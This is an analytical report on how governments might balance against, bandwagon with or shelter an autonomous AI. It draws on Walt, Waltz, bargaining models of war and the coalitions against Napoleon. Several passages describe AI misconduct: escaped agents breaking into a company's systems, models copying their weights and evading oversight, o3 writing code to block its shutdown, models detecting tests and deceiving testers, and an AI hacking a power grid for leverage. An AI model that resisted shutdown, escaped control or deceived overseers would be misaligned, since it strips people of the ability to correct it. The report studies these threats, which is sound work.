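# Would states balance against, bandwagon with or shelter an autonomous AI?

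## What do balancing, bandwagoning and sheltering mean, and what would an autonomous AI be?

In theories of alliance, states facing a dangerous power can join forces against it, side with it, or stay out of the way and hope that others stop it. Political scientists drew these options from the history of states facing other states, such as Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany. Governments would face much the same choices over a powerful AI system that nobody controlled.

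Suppose such a system is running on computers in several countries. It rents some of them with money it has earned or stolen, and uses others without their owners' knowledge. Neither the company that built it nor that company's government can switch it off. It has taken data from one government and offered to help another, perhaps with a military or economic problem. Each government has to decide whether to hunt the system down, come to terms with it, let it stay or wait for others to act. To decide well, each has to guess what the others will do, because a system that loses its machines in one country may keep running in another.

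Here, an *autonomous AI* is an AI system, or a group of AI agents, that pursues goals and that no government or company directs or can stop. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to take actions such as running code or sending messages. The *home state* is the country where the AI's developer is headquartered. A *host state* is any country where the AI runs, whether or not the government there knows.

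### Power and threat

Alliance theory starts from anarchy, which in this field means only that no government stands above states. A state under attack has no police to call, and no court has the power to make another state keep a treaty. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the idea its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). His theory needed only two assumptions, which John Mearsheimer sets out in *Reckless States and Realism*. The first is that states are the key actors and have no higher authority over them. The second is that they want above all to survive, which means guarding their sovereignty. Each state will therefore care a great deal about how its strength compares with that of its possible rivals.

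From this Waltz concluded that second-rank states, if they are free to choose, join the weaker side, since "it is the stronger side that threatens them". Stephen Walt, who later amended the theory, quotes this passage in *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (1988). Waltz added that the weaker side is safer only if its coalition can become strong enough to deter the other side from attacking. The coalitions against Germany in the two world wars eventually became that strong. A coalition against an AI stronger than any single state might not, and then Waltz's reason for joining it would no longer apply.

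Waltz was also explaining why balances of power keep forming in the system of states as a whole, whereas most people want to know what one government will do in one crisis. Christensen and Snyder (1990) complain in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* that a reader can sometimes derive a policy and its exact opposite from Waltz's premises. Anyone who wants to predict what particular states will do has to add something to those premises.

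In a 1985 article and then in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt added threat to power as an explanation for alliances, arguing that states align against whoever is most dangerous to them. His figures show why he thought power alone was not enough. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, so if states simply opposed the strongest, Western Europe should have sided with Moscow. By the 1980s the United States and its allies led the Soviet side by more than three to one in output, which was hardly a balance of power. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to one. Walt's explanation for their alliance is that Germany's conduct had made it the greater danger.

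He named four sources of threat. *Aggregate power* is the total of a state's resources, such as population, industry and armed forces. *Geographic proximity* matters because a nearby state can usually do more harm than a distant one. *Offensive power* is the capacity to attack others, which a large and rich state may lack. *Aggressive intentions* are the aims that other governments believe a state has. This source most distinguishes Walt's theory from Waltz's, because it means two equally strong states can provoke different reactions. Proximity, at least, is hard to apply to an AI, because the machines it runs on may be inside the country it threatens.

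In what he calls *balance-of-threat theory*, Walt expects states to resist far more often than they give in. One reason he gives in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) is that allying with the dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", so a state does better among partners who could not easily dominate it. That argument seems to apply to an AI too, perhaps with more force, since governments have long practice in judging one another's benevolence and almost none in judging a machine's.

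Scholars have mostly held that states resist a rising power, but statesmen have tended to fear or hope that states would flock to it, as Schweller (1994) notes in *Bandwagoning for Profit*. Dean Acheson, then a senior American diplomat, warned the US cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell into the Russian orbit, Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe would feel the effects. A government that thinks as Acheson did would expect many others to follow the first country that made terms with an AI.

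### What a government can do

*Balancing* means building up one's own strength or joining with others to resist a threatening power. In October 1946, for example, Iran's government threw the pro-Soviet Tudeh party out of its cabinet and prepared to retake Azerbaijan, a breakaway province under Soviet protection, although Washington had promised Iran very little. Balancing against an AI might involve searching data centres, cutting off payments and sharing investigators' findings more than mobilising an army.

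*Bandwagoning* means aligning with the threatening or stronger power. Walt uses the word for giving in to a threat, as Bulgaria did when it joined the Axis in March 1941 with German troops massed across the Danube. Schweller thinks this is too narrow, because states also join the winning side for gain, sometimes when nobody is threatening them. Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when the French army was all but beaten, because it hoped for a share of the spoils. Schweller argues that states balance to keep what they have and usually bandwagon to get more.

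The wider meaning of bandwagoning, which covers both fear and gain, is the useful one for an autonomous AI. An AI that threatened no particular state would find no partners if states bandwagoned only out of fear, but if Schweller is right that they also do so for gain, it would only need something worth offering them.

*Buck-passing* means leaving other states to resist a threat. When Hitler's troops marched into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that it was time for Britain to take the lead against Germany. Christensen and Snyder argue that a state may pass the buck to avoid the burden of resisting, or because it expects to come out stronger while the others weaken each other.

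Christensen and Snyder attribute buck-passing to leaders' beliefs about whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage. Before 1914 Europe's leaders believed that the attacker had the advantage and that an ally could collapse within weeks, so they tied themselves to their allies unconditionally and followed them into war. Christensen and Snyder call this opposite error *chain-ganging*. Before 1939 leaders believed that the defender had the advantage, so they thought they could safely let another state act first. Both beliefs were mistaken, but they shaped policy anyway. For an AI, the corresponding belief would be about whether it could still be stopped later. A government convinced that it could always shut the AI down next year would have little reason to do so now.

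Waltz held that buck-passing disappears when there are only two superpowers, because no other state is strong enough to stop either of them. His argument depends on the threat being one of the two. If the threat were an AI belonging to neither, each superpower could again hope that the other would deal with it.

*Hedging* means maintaining relations with both sides without committing fully to either. Singapore, for example, lets American warships operate from its naval base while China remains its largest trading partner. A government hedging over an AI might help draft a plan to shut it down while quietly staying in contact with it.

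*Sheltering* means giving the AI computing power, territory or legal protection against others who want it shut down. States have sheltered people in similar ways. In 1920 the Netherlands refused to hand over Wilhelm II, the German emperor who had fled there at the end of the First World War, to the Allies, who wanted to try him. The standard vocabulary of alliances has no close equivalent because the powers in Waltz's and Walt's theories have countries of their own. An AI has to run on machines in somebody's jurisdiction, so while it has no territory it needs a host that either consents to its presence or hasn't noticed it.

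Scholars of small states use "shelter" to describe a weak state seeking a protector, as when Iceland, which has no army, relies on the United States and NATO. In this report, sheltering means a state protecting an AI.

These responses can overlap. A government that hosts an AI in return for its services is both sheltering and bandwagoning. A government that knows which server an AI runs on, but leaves it running because a raid would be expensive, may be passing the buck, though its neighbours will probably call it sheltering.

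Several of Walt's critics look inside the state and ask whose safety the choice serves. Deborah Larson argues that a weak regime may side with a strong outside power because doing so helps it stay in office, by ending subversion from abroad or bringing in money. Steven David coined the word *omnibalancing* for leaders who weigh domestic enemies along with foreign ones, and cites Egypt's turn to the United States in the 1970s. Schweller thinks Walt's theory survives these objections fairly well, since Walt himself expected weak states to bandwagon. Even so, the critics identify a motive that an analysis of rival powers alone would miss. A ruler who fears a coup might want an AI's help even if it made the country as a whole less safe.

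### Escaped agents, an entrenched AI and a dominant AI

How much of this vocabulary applies depends on how strong the system is. Three cases cover most of the range.

*Escaped agents* are AI agents acting outside their limits on other people's computers, with no lasting resources of their own. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Escaped agents are a borderline case of an autonomous AI, because their developer can usually cut them off once it knows what they are doing. They have little to offer an ally, so bandwagoning with them makes no sense. A government can ignore them, help to stop them, or try to exploit the systems they have broken into.

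An *entrenched AI* has its own money, copies and computing power in several countries, but is weaker than a major state. It remains hypothetical in late 2026, though research has found some of the abilities it would need separately. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) list signs that models could copy out their own weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), set up rented cloud computers and evade oversight. The three, who worked at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, warn that a powerful rogue AI could become a "novel class of threat actor". Showing these abilities separately is still some way from combining them and surviving for months while governments search. An AI that managed this might be most like a rich criminal network with safe houses in several countries. Governments could then choose any response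 from balancing to sheltering.

A *dominant AI*, also hypothetical, is more powerful than any single state. Balancing against it would require a coalition, which might lose. The roles in sheltering would mostly reverse, since an AI that strong would hardly need a government's protection. A small state might instead seek the AI's protection, which is what small-state scholars mean by sheltering.

A system could pass from one case to the next, so governments would be choosing partly on a guess about where it was heading. Walt also argues in his 1985 article that states risk their own survival if they fail to curb a would-be dominant power before it grows too strong. An entrenched AI might do less damage than many armed groups and still call for a much harder response, if governments believed it was on its way to dominance.

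### Treating the system as a party

Whether a theory of states can stretch this far is open to doubt. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, was defending his approach against people who thought it obsolete, and he granted them that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it contemplated have changed. An autonomous AI would leave one of those conditions alone. Governments would still have no authority above them to which they could hand the problem. Gordon Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations from the first half of 2026, found no concrete international agreements on the security risks of advanced AI, though he thought that Washington and Beijing shared an obvious interest in averting what he called "AI anarchy". (He meant machines out of human control, which is not the anarchy of the theorists.)

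With an autonomous AI, governments would be reacting to something different. Generous and colleagues observe that defence planning deals with human opponents, whether or not they act for a state. A self-directed AI would have different motives, and it might be impossible to deter or threaten. The theory is therefore a better account of the governments that choose than of the AI.

Asking whether states would side with or against an autonomous AI assumes that the system can be treated as a party with aims. This means that it keeps working towards certain outcomes and responds to obstacles and offers, steadily enough for a government to form expectations about it. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can really have goals or intentions, but the alliance question doesn't depend on the answer. Waltz made a similar simplification when he treated a state of many millions of people as having one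 overriding wish, to survive. Some test results already give reason to treat AI systems this way. Goldstein cites a stress test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to block an attempt to shut it down. A government that saw this happen outside a laboratory would have to plan for a system that resists being switched off, whatever it thought about machine minds.

The assumption is weakest for escaped agents, which may still be doing a task someone gave them, and for large groups of copies with different goals. In such cases a government can still search a data centre, but bargaining would be much harder because there might be no single party to keep the agreement.

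## How threatening would an autonomous AI look to a government?

Walt developed his four sources of threat for states, and some apply better than others to an autonomous AI. Nobody knows how to measure such an AI's power, and it may be running on machines close to the government offices assessing it. How a government judges each source will largely decide whether it sees the AI as an enemy or as broken software.

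### Power

Governments struggle to measure even one another's power. Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, notes that no single measure exists. One example it gives is the Correlates of War Project's index, which combines six figures: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. An autonomous AI would score zero on most of these, and its electricity use would count toward the score of the country hosting its machines.

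An analyst would do better to ask how many copies of the AI are running, on what hardware and with how much money, and how capable each copy is. An AI in hiding would conceal the first three, and capability is uncertain even in a laboratory. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They worry that two states might misjudge each other's AI and go to war, each expecting to win. A government would know even less about an AI with no state behind it, because there would be no budgets, parades or defectors to learn from.

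An AI's power could also grow faster than a state's. A country needs decades to build a steel industry, while an AI with enough money might double the number of its copies in days. But more copies would not make any one of them smarter. Each copy also needs a machine to run on, so an entrenched AI would probably grow only as fast as its income. On this source of threat, escaped agents score low and an entrenched AI scores somewhere in the middle, with a wide margin of error. A dominant AI scores high by definition.

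### Proximity

Armies lose strength as they move away from home, which helps keep distant powers at peace. Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that nothing similar would obviously hold for an AI. (This is the philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, not the Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations essay.) An attack over a network takes about as much effort to launch from another continent as from the next street, so by Walt's measure the AI is close to every connected country.

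But nearness also makes an AI easier to stop. A government that finds the AI in a data centre at home can send the police or cut the power. If the machines are abroad, it has to persuade another government to act, or break in. So an AI, unlike a hostile army, may be more threatening when it is farther away and out of the government's reach.

That advantage shrinks if the AI shares its machines with a bank or a hospital. Goldstein also notes that data centres may be located inside cities, where an attack could kill many civilians. This risk should worry a foreign government planning an air strike more than the host government, which has less violent ways to shut down a data centre.

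### Offensive power

An autonomous AI has no infantry and cannot hold ground. The best public evidence about what it could do concerns hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that leading models' ability to carry out cyber tasks on their own was ahead of the earlier trend. In September, according to The Next Web, the institute found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested without its cyber safeguards, sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. It did so several times as often as an earlier OpenAI model. The testers gave these models computers to run on, which an AI in hiding would have to find for itself.

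Beyond hacking, some analysts fear that AI could locate a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so neutralise its nuclear deterrent, according to Rendall and colleagues. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such methods even if a superintelligent AI devised them. Both sides assume an AI that works with a state's sensors and missiles. An entrenched AI would have neither, so it would have considerable offensive power in networks but little elsewhere, unless it could get people to act for it.

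### Intentions

Walt could use speeches, treaties and broken promises to judge how governments saw Germany or the Soviet Union. Governments misread even that kind of evidence. In *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation*, he writes that the slow response to Nazi Germany ended only when events had cleared up the confusion about Hitler's ultimate aims.

An autonomous AI would have no diplomatic record and no ideology in the usual sense. It might have a record of tests from before it escaped, but Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour. Knowing how developers trained the system would reveal little about its goals, because training rewards a model for its behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. A government could place little trust in the system's own account of its aims,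 since current models already deceive people in some tests.

The motives of escaped agents are easier to infer than those of an entrenched AI, because somebody gave the agents a task and the developer may have logs of what they did. The developer's logs of an entrenched AI stop when it leaves the developer's machines. Unsurprisingly, players in a RAND exercise wanted to understand the AI's motives.

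Walt calls this source of threat "aggressive intentions", a label that also leaves out what may be the most likely danger. Rendall and colleagues stress that a superintelligent AI could do great harm without being hostile, by consuming resources that people need while pursuing something else. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a dam. A government would still have good reason to resist if it learned that an AI bore it no ill will but meant to take half the country's electricity.

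The scores below are rough judgements, and the last row is the least certain.

| Source of threat | Escaped agents | Entrenched AI | Dominant AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | Low | Middling, hard to count | High by definition |
| Proximity | High for owners of the systems they enter | High wherever it can connect | High everywhere |
| Offensive power | Hacking only, sometimes serious | Strong in networks, weak outside them | High |
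| Aggressive intentions | Often traceable to a task | Unknown | Unknown |

### How a war could start that neither side wanted

A government that thought an AI dangerous might still prefer a settlement to a fight, and so might the AI. Goldstein asks why they could fail to reach one. He limits his argument to AIs that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason about what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as people. He thinks much weaker systems pose little risk and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with people. His argument therefore applies best to an entrenched AI, and to a dominant AI only if its lead is modest.

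Goldstein uses Fearon's 1995 *bargaining model of war*. Two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a share *d* of the pot. Fighting is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add up to 1 − *d*, so peace leaves an extra *d* to share. Both sides do better than war under any deal that gives A between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). (Goldstein prints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which looks like a slip because it is what B expects from fighting.) If A has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, and both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

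A government and an entrenched AI might bargain over computing power, and the deal might let the AI keep some machines if it left all others alone. In the model, such a deal always exists as long as both sides agree about *p* and keep their word.

The government and the AI may well disagree about *p*. Suppose the government puts its chance of winning at 80% while the AI puts its own at 60%. If war would again destroy a fifth of the pot, the government expects 0.64 from fighting and the AI expects 0.48. Together these exceed the whole pot, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein calls this an *information failure* and gives many reasons to expect one. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of victory. There are no past wars between an AI and a government to learn from, and some weapons that kill people would not harm software. An AI might also analyse the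 same evidence quite differently from a general staff, and each side would have reasons to bluff.

Human overconfidence seems to me the most plausible of his reasons, though "seems" is all the evidence allows.

Goldstein observes that many people doubt AI systems could ever be real agents. Officials who share that doubt would in effect put their chance of victory at 100%. In the example above, such a government would expect 0.8 from fighting, and could reach a deal only if the AI put its own chance of winning at 25% or less.

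Goldstein's second cause of war is a *power shift*, a form of commitment problem in which a deal fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it once the other has grown stronger. Suppose the two sides divide the pot this year and again next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes the 80% of the pot that the war leaves in each year. The government would have a 90% chance of winning now, so war is worth 0.72 a year to it, or 1.44 in total. By next year, the AI will have grown so much that it would have the 90% chance, and it would accept no less than 0.72, leaving the government 0.28. Even if the AI gave up the entire pot this year, peace would bring the government only 1.28, so the government attacks now. Both would do better if the AI could promise to ask for little next year, but the government has no reason to believe the promise.

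This happens only if the shift is large. If the AI's chance next year were only 50%, the government could get as much as 1.6 from peace and a deal would be possible. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who similarly argues that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the challenger's potential for growth is limited. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor is one of Goldstein's examples of a state acting before a shift could happen.

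He expects AI to grow stronger for three reasons. More data and computing power improve models fairly predictably, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may come to improve themselves. The first reason is weaker for an autonomous AI than for AI in general, because companies pay for the data and computing power. An AI cut off from its developer would have to fund its own improvement while companies went on training better models, some of which governments could use to hunt it. In that case the AI would be the declining side, and so the one with a motive to strike early.

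Alliances can shift power too. The political scientists Benson and Smith (2021) note that few shifts in international relations are as large as the formation or expansion of a military alliance. An AI that saw governments assembling a coalition against it might act before they finished. A state about to sign a pact with an AI might likewise provoke an attack from its rivals.

Some bargains would change who is stronger. Goldstein's clearest example is an off-switch. An AI that accepted one would be weaker and would have to rely on the government's goodwill from then on. That goodwill is hard to guarantee, since the next election may bring in leaders who never agreed to the deal.

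The third cause, *missing focal points*, affects how far a war would spread once it had begun. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does better by holding back only if it expects the other to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies form such expectations around conspicuous lines, such as a shoreline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These lines work best when each side can reciprocate, but an AI may have no cities or civilians for a government to spare.

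Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry, for example by matching each human city to a cluster of computers or by giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica. An AI that survived by hiding would have to be very trusting to move to a known location, where air forces could attack it.

Generous and colleagues doubt that anyone could deter an uncontrolled AI. If they are right, bargaining might never begin. Yet they also describe this AI as self-preserving, which suggests it has something to lose. Their doubt is more convincing for a system with thousands of copies, which might lose very little if any one data centre were destroyed.

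### The security dilemma

Goldstein starts from conflicting goals, but fear alone might be enough to start a fight. In a *security dilemma*, one side's efforts to protect itself make the other side less safe. Rendall and colleagues describe one that could arise before an AI became superintelligent, while people could still stop it. People would fear that the AI was about to gain the advantage, and the AI would expect them to try to shut it down. Each might then have an incentive to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

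An entrenched AI that wants only to keep running might put copies in more countries as insurance against a raid. Governments would see it spreading and, unable to tell whether it was preparing an attack, would search harder. The AI might then break into a power company to have something to threaten them with, a kind of leverage that Rendall and colleagues also foresee. By then it would be dangerous, although neither side had set out to harm the other.

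The dilemma is more urgent if the AI could not survive a first strike. An AI whose every copy could be destroyed in one raid would have to act before the raid came, whereas one with well-hidden copies could wait, much as a state with nuclear submarines can. Governments might therefore face an AI under less pressure to act once they could no longer destroy it, but the prospect of losing that ability would give them a reason to move sooner.

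### A threat or a fault?

This may overstate the threat, because an AI runs on chips that it cannot make, in buildings that people power, cool and repair. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and they cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. An official who thought this way would treat the AI as a fault to fix, and would call the developer and the data centre before calling any ally.

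That official would usually be right about escaped agents. An entrenched AI is harder to dismiss, because it needs human suppliers but doesn't depend on any one government's. It could use a front company to rent machines from a provider that didn't know who the customer was. The provider's technicians would replace its broken parts along with everyone else's. Governments could deprive it of computing power by shutting down every machine it might be using, but that would also shut down much of their own economies.

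Generous and colleagues warn that sanctions, legal liability and even force may lose their effect once an AI can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply switch off a superintelligent AI, since it could spread copies through the internet or persuade someone to leave it running. Their argument is about an AI far cleverer than any human, so it applies less to an entrenched AI, which might be good at hacking and still run out of money.

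A dependent opponent can still be dangerous. In 1941 Japan relied on the United States for most of its oil, and when Washington cut off the supply, Japan's leaders chose war over running out. An AI that expected governments to cut off its chips or electricity might make the same choice. But as long as it needed people to maintain its machines, it would have a reason to avoid a war that might kill them or wreck the power grid. Goldstein recommends more trade between people and AIs partly because trade makes peace more valuable to both.

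At first, governments' beliefs about the threat may matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligent AI to dismiss it as science fiction, and so to underestimate the risk of losing control. In Walt's theory, states respond to the threats they perceive, so a government that saw only a technical fault would have no reason to look for allies, even if the AI was becoming entrenched.

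### When the four sources disagree

An AI could rank high on some sources of threat and low on others. Escaped agents in a dam's control system would be close and able to do harm, but they would have little power and perhaps no aim beyond finishing a task. An entrenched AI might spend years paying its bills and attacking nobody while its resources grew. A dominant AI could rank as high as possible on the first three sources and still behave so well, or offer so much, that many governments preferred to leave it alone.

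The theory doesn't specify how much weight each source of threat should have. Two equally powerful AIs could provoke different reactions, just as two equally strong states can, if one had only rented servers and the other had blacked out a port. For a single AI with no track record, the theory predicts that governments will resist if they judge its aims to be aggressive and respond more mildly if they don't, but they have to make that judgement themselves.

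Governments could wait for more evidence. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, a book on how states respond to potential threats such as a rising China, treats what they stand to gain or lose by waiting as a central question. Waiting carries little risk if the AI is weak and growing slowly, and its conduct in the meantime may reveal something about its aims. If the AI is growing fast, a government may lose its last chance to stop it while still studying its intentions. An AI that understood this would have a strong reason to behave well during that time, whatever it planned to do afterwards.

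## How often have states joined forces against a rising power?

Governments that wait to learn an AI's aims are betting that they can still combine against it later. Waltz expected rising powers to provoke such coalitions, and wrote in 1988 that "in international politics, success leads to failure" (quoted in Schweller). Scholars have since tested this idea on the modern Middle East, five centuries of European politics and ancient empires, and it fits some of these cases much better than others.

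### The Middle East, Europe and the sea

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt examined 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, involving 86 decisions by governments to ally. Governments allied to resist a threat far more often than to give in to one, and those that gave in were mostly weak. In October 1955, for example, Egypt and Syria signed a defence pact after Iraq joined Turkey and Britain in the Baghdad Pact, which Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, saw as a move against him.

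Walt started from alliances, so a government that saw a threat and did nothing would barely appear in his data. Most of the threats also came from neighbours such as Iraq or Israel, and none of these neighbours was about to dominate everyone else.

In a 2005 article in *Security Studies*, Jack Levy and William Thompson examined Europe from 1495 to 1999. They found that the great powers systematically combined against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but did not do so against weaker leading land powers (summarized in Levy and Thompson 2007, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*). This suggests that European coalitions tended to form late. The finding rests on few examples, since only a handful of states, such as Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany, ever came that close.

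Leading sea powers met much less resistance. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that coalitions against them became fewer and smaller as power grew more concentrated, and that great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. They argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

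Their finding may help explain why no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War. In *Illusion of Unilateralism Revisited*, Layne concedes that he was wrong to predict in 1993 that new great powers would emerge to counterbalance the United States. He still thinks his reasoning was sound, and that China's rise may gradually be fulfilling the prediction.

An entrenched AI would resemble a sea power in some ways, since it could not occupy a province and might sell services that many governments wanted. On this evidence, governments would be slow to unite against it. But unlike an offshore fleet, the AI would run on machines inside their borders. If it began taking over data centres and power stations, governments might unite against it as they did against Napoleon.

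### Powers that overcame the rest

Europe may be a poor guide to other places. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (William Wohlforth and colleagues, 2007) found no general tendency towards balance in eight case studies from outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years. Some groups of states stayed divided for centuries, and others ended up under a single ruler.

The first case in the companion book, *Balance of Power in World History*, edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), is Assyria between 900 and 600 BCE. In 853 BCE about a dozen kings, including those of Damascus and Israel, fought an Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria and seem to have stopped it. More than a century later Damascus and Israel attacked Judah, whose king, Ahaz, paid Assyria to rescue him. Assyria took Damascus in 732 BCE, destroyed the kingdom of Israel about ten years later and kept Judah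 as a vassal. In China, the state of Qin broke up alliances against it partly through bribes and separate deals. It then conquered its last six rivals in about ten years, finishing in 221 BCE.

A coalition can also form in time and lose. *Collections* (2023), a history essay, describes how Greek states combined against Athens, then Sparta, then Thebes, but failed to contain Macedon. Rome later defeated at least two large coalitions that tried to reduce its power, the first in the Third Samnite War (298–290 BCE).

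Wohlforth and colleagues argue that conquest often depended on factors that balance-of-power theory leaves out, such as whether the conqueror could govern what it had taken. Distant governors kept the taxes or rebelled. Outside powers could also restore a balance, as the United States did in Europe in 1917. A dominant AI might escape both limits. It could use copies of itself as administrators, provided the copies kept the same goals, and there would be no outside power left to intervene.

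*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a political scientist's summary of his review of four books on the subject, concludes that the books' combined evidence refutes the stronger versions of the theory. He thinks the evidence might still be compatible with a weaker version, in which states feel pressure to resist a rising power but a balance is not guaranteed.

### What most states did

Paul Schroeder, a historian of diplomacy, denied that even Europe fitted the theory. In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), he reviewed about three centuries of European politics and found that most states avoided balancing if they could. Many tried *hiding*, his term for ignoring the danger, declaring neutrality or relying on someone else for protection. Others joined the stronger side, which he thought was more common than balancing, especially among small states. Some tried *transcending*,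 which meant settling the underlying problem through a general agreement or shared rules. States often balanced only when something else had failed or an attack had left them no choice.

Another historian could classify some of Schroeder's cases differently. In *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995), the political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman suggested in reply to him that evidence against Waltz's claim might still fit another branch of realism, which expects a dominant power to bring stability. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), objected that if realism counts as right whether states resist or submit, no evidence could count against it.

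Fiammenghi also points out that scholars use "balancing" both for what states do and for the result. If one state arms heavily against a rising power while three others do nothing, most of the states have failed to balance, but the one that armed may have restored the balance by itself. Schroeder asked what most states did, while Levy and Thompson asked whether great powers formed a coalition, so their findings may all be right.

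Defeating an entrenched AI might require more states to take part than defeating Napoleon did. A few strong armies could defeat him while small states stayed out of the way, but an AI driven out of twenty states could keep running in a twenty-first whose government was hiding, in Schroeder's sense.

### The coalitions against Napoleon

France was at war with much of Europe for most of the period from 1792 to 1815, first under revolutionary governments and then under Napoleon. Historians usually count seven coalitions against it. The first five failed, and several of their members spent years on the French side. The table shows when seven states came to terms with France and when they finally broke with it.

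| State | Came to terms with France | Final break |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Peace in 1795, alliance in 1796 | May 1808, as Napoleon took over its throne |
| Bavaria | Alliance in August 1805 | October 1813 |
| Prussia | Peace in 1795; defeat in 1806–07; alliance in 1812 | March 1813 |
| Saxony | Alliance in December 1806, after defeat | Its troops defected in October 1813, but its king did not |
| Russia | Alliance in July 1807, after defeat | June 1812, when Napoleon invaded |
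| Denmark | Alliance in October 1807, after Britain bombarded Copenhagen | January 1814 |
| Austria | Peace after defeats in 1797, 1801, 1805 and 1809; alliance in 1812 | August 1813 |

Schroeder saw much hiding and bandwagoning in this record. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo did too, arguing in 1996 that Napoleon used threats and rewards to keep his opponents apart, although together they were stronger than he was.

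Whiteneck (2001) disagrees with all three in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, arguing that these states made terms with France because they had lost to it. Austria gave in after the battles of Marengo and Hohenlinden in 1800 and again after Austerlitz in December 1805, Prussia after Jena in 1806, and Russia after Friedland in 1807. By his count, five of seven states fought before they submitted. Most of them also went back to war when they could. Between 1792 and 1815, Russia spent 13½ years at war with France, Austria 13 and Prussia 8, compared with Britain's 22.

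His argument works well for Austria, which lost four wars and fought a fifth. It is less convincing for Prussia, which made peace in 1795 and stayed neutral for eleven years while the others fought. (Whiteneck says Prussia fought beside Austria in 1809, but it stayed out of that war.) Napoleon clearly did offer rewards, and some governments accepted them. Bavaria signed its alliance with him in August 1805, before the fighting in Germany had begun. Its ruler became a king and received the Tyrol, which Napoleon had taken from Austria. After its defeat, Russia used its own alliance with him to take Finland from Sweden.

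Part of this dispute is about how to define bandwagoning. Whiteneck doesn't count a state that submits to overwhelming force as bandwagoning, especially if it changes sides again at the first opportunity. Walt's definition, which covers Bulgaria in 1941, would include such a state. However their choice is classified, Austria and Prussia together sent about 50,000 men to help Napoleon invade Russia in 1812.

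That invasion destroyed most of Napoleon's army, and his allies began to leave. In the last days of 1812, the general commanding the Prussian troops signed a truce with the Russians without his king's permission. Prussia declared war on France in March 1813. Austria offered to mediate through the spring and early summer, then joined the coalition in August after Napoleon rejected its terms. Bavaria changed sides about a week before the battle of Leipzig in October, and Saxon troops went over to the coalition during the battle. Denmark remained allied with France until January 1814 and lost Norway as a result.

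Whiteneck thinks British leadership was decisive. He argues that the weaker continental powers fought when Britain was engaged and hid when it was not. British subsidies to allies rose from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in 1803–1812, and from 1808 Britain kept an army fighting in Spain and Portugal. Yet Austria had British money in 1805 and 1809 and lost both times. British leadership seems to have kept resistance alive, but it could not defeat Napoleon until he made a disastrous mistake.

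### Why resistance came late or failed

One reason was doubt about where the danger lay. In the early 1790s Prussia, Austria and Russia were watching Poland at least as closely as France. They divided up the last of Poland in 1795, the year Prussia left the war against France. An entrenched AI would create more doubt than revolutionary France did, since its strength and aims would be much harder to judge. A dominant AI would be easier to recognise, but by then it might be too late to resist.

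Some governments recognise a danger and still respond weakly. In *Unanswered Threats* (2004), Schweller uses *underbalancing* for cases in which a state does too little against an aggressor that it cannot appease and that cannot be stopped without its effort. He argues that a state is less willing to resist when its leaders disagree about the threat or the remedy, or have split into rival factions. Social divisions also make it less able to resist, as does a government that might not survive the demands of rearmament. In France in the 1930s, for example, many conservatives feared communism at least as much as they feared Hitler, and cabinets kept falling. Because Schweller relies on case studies, he can explain particular failures better than he can show how common they are.

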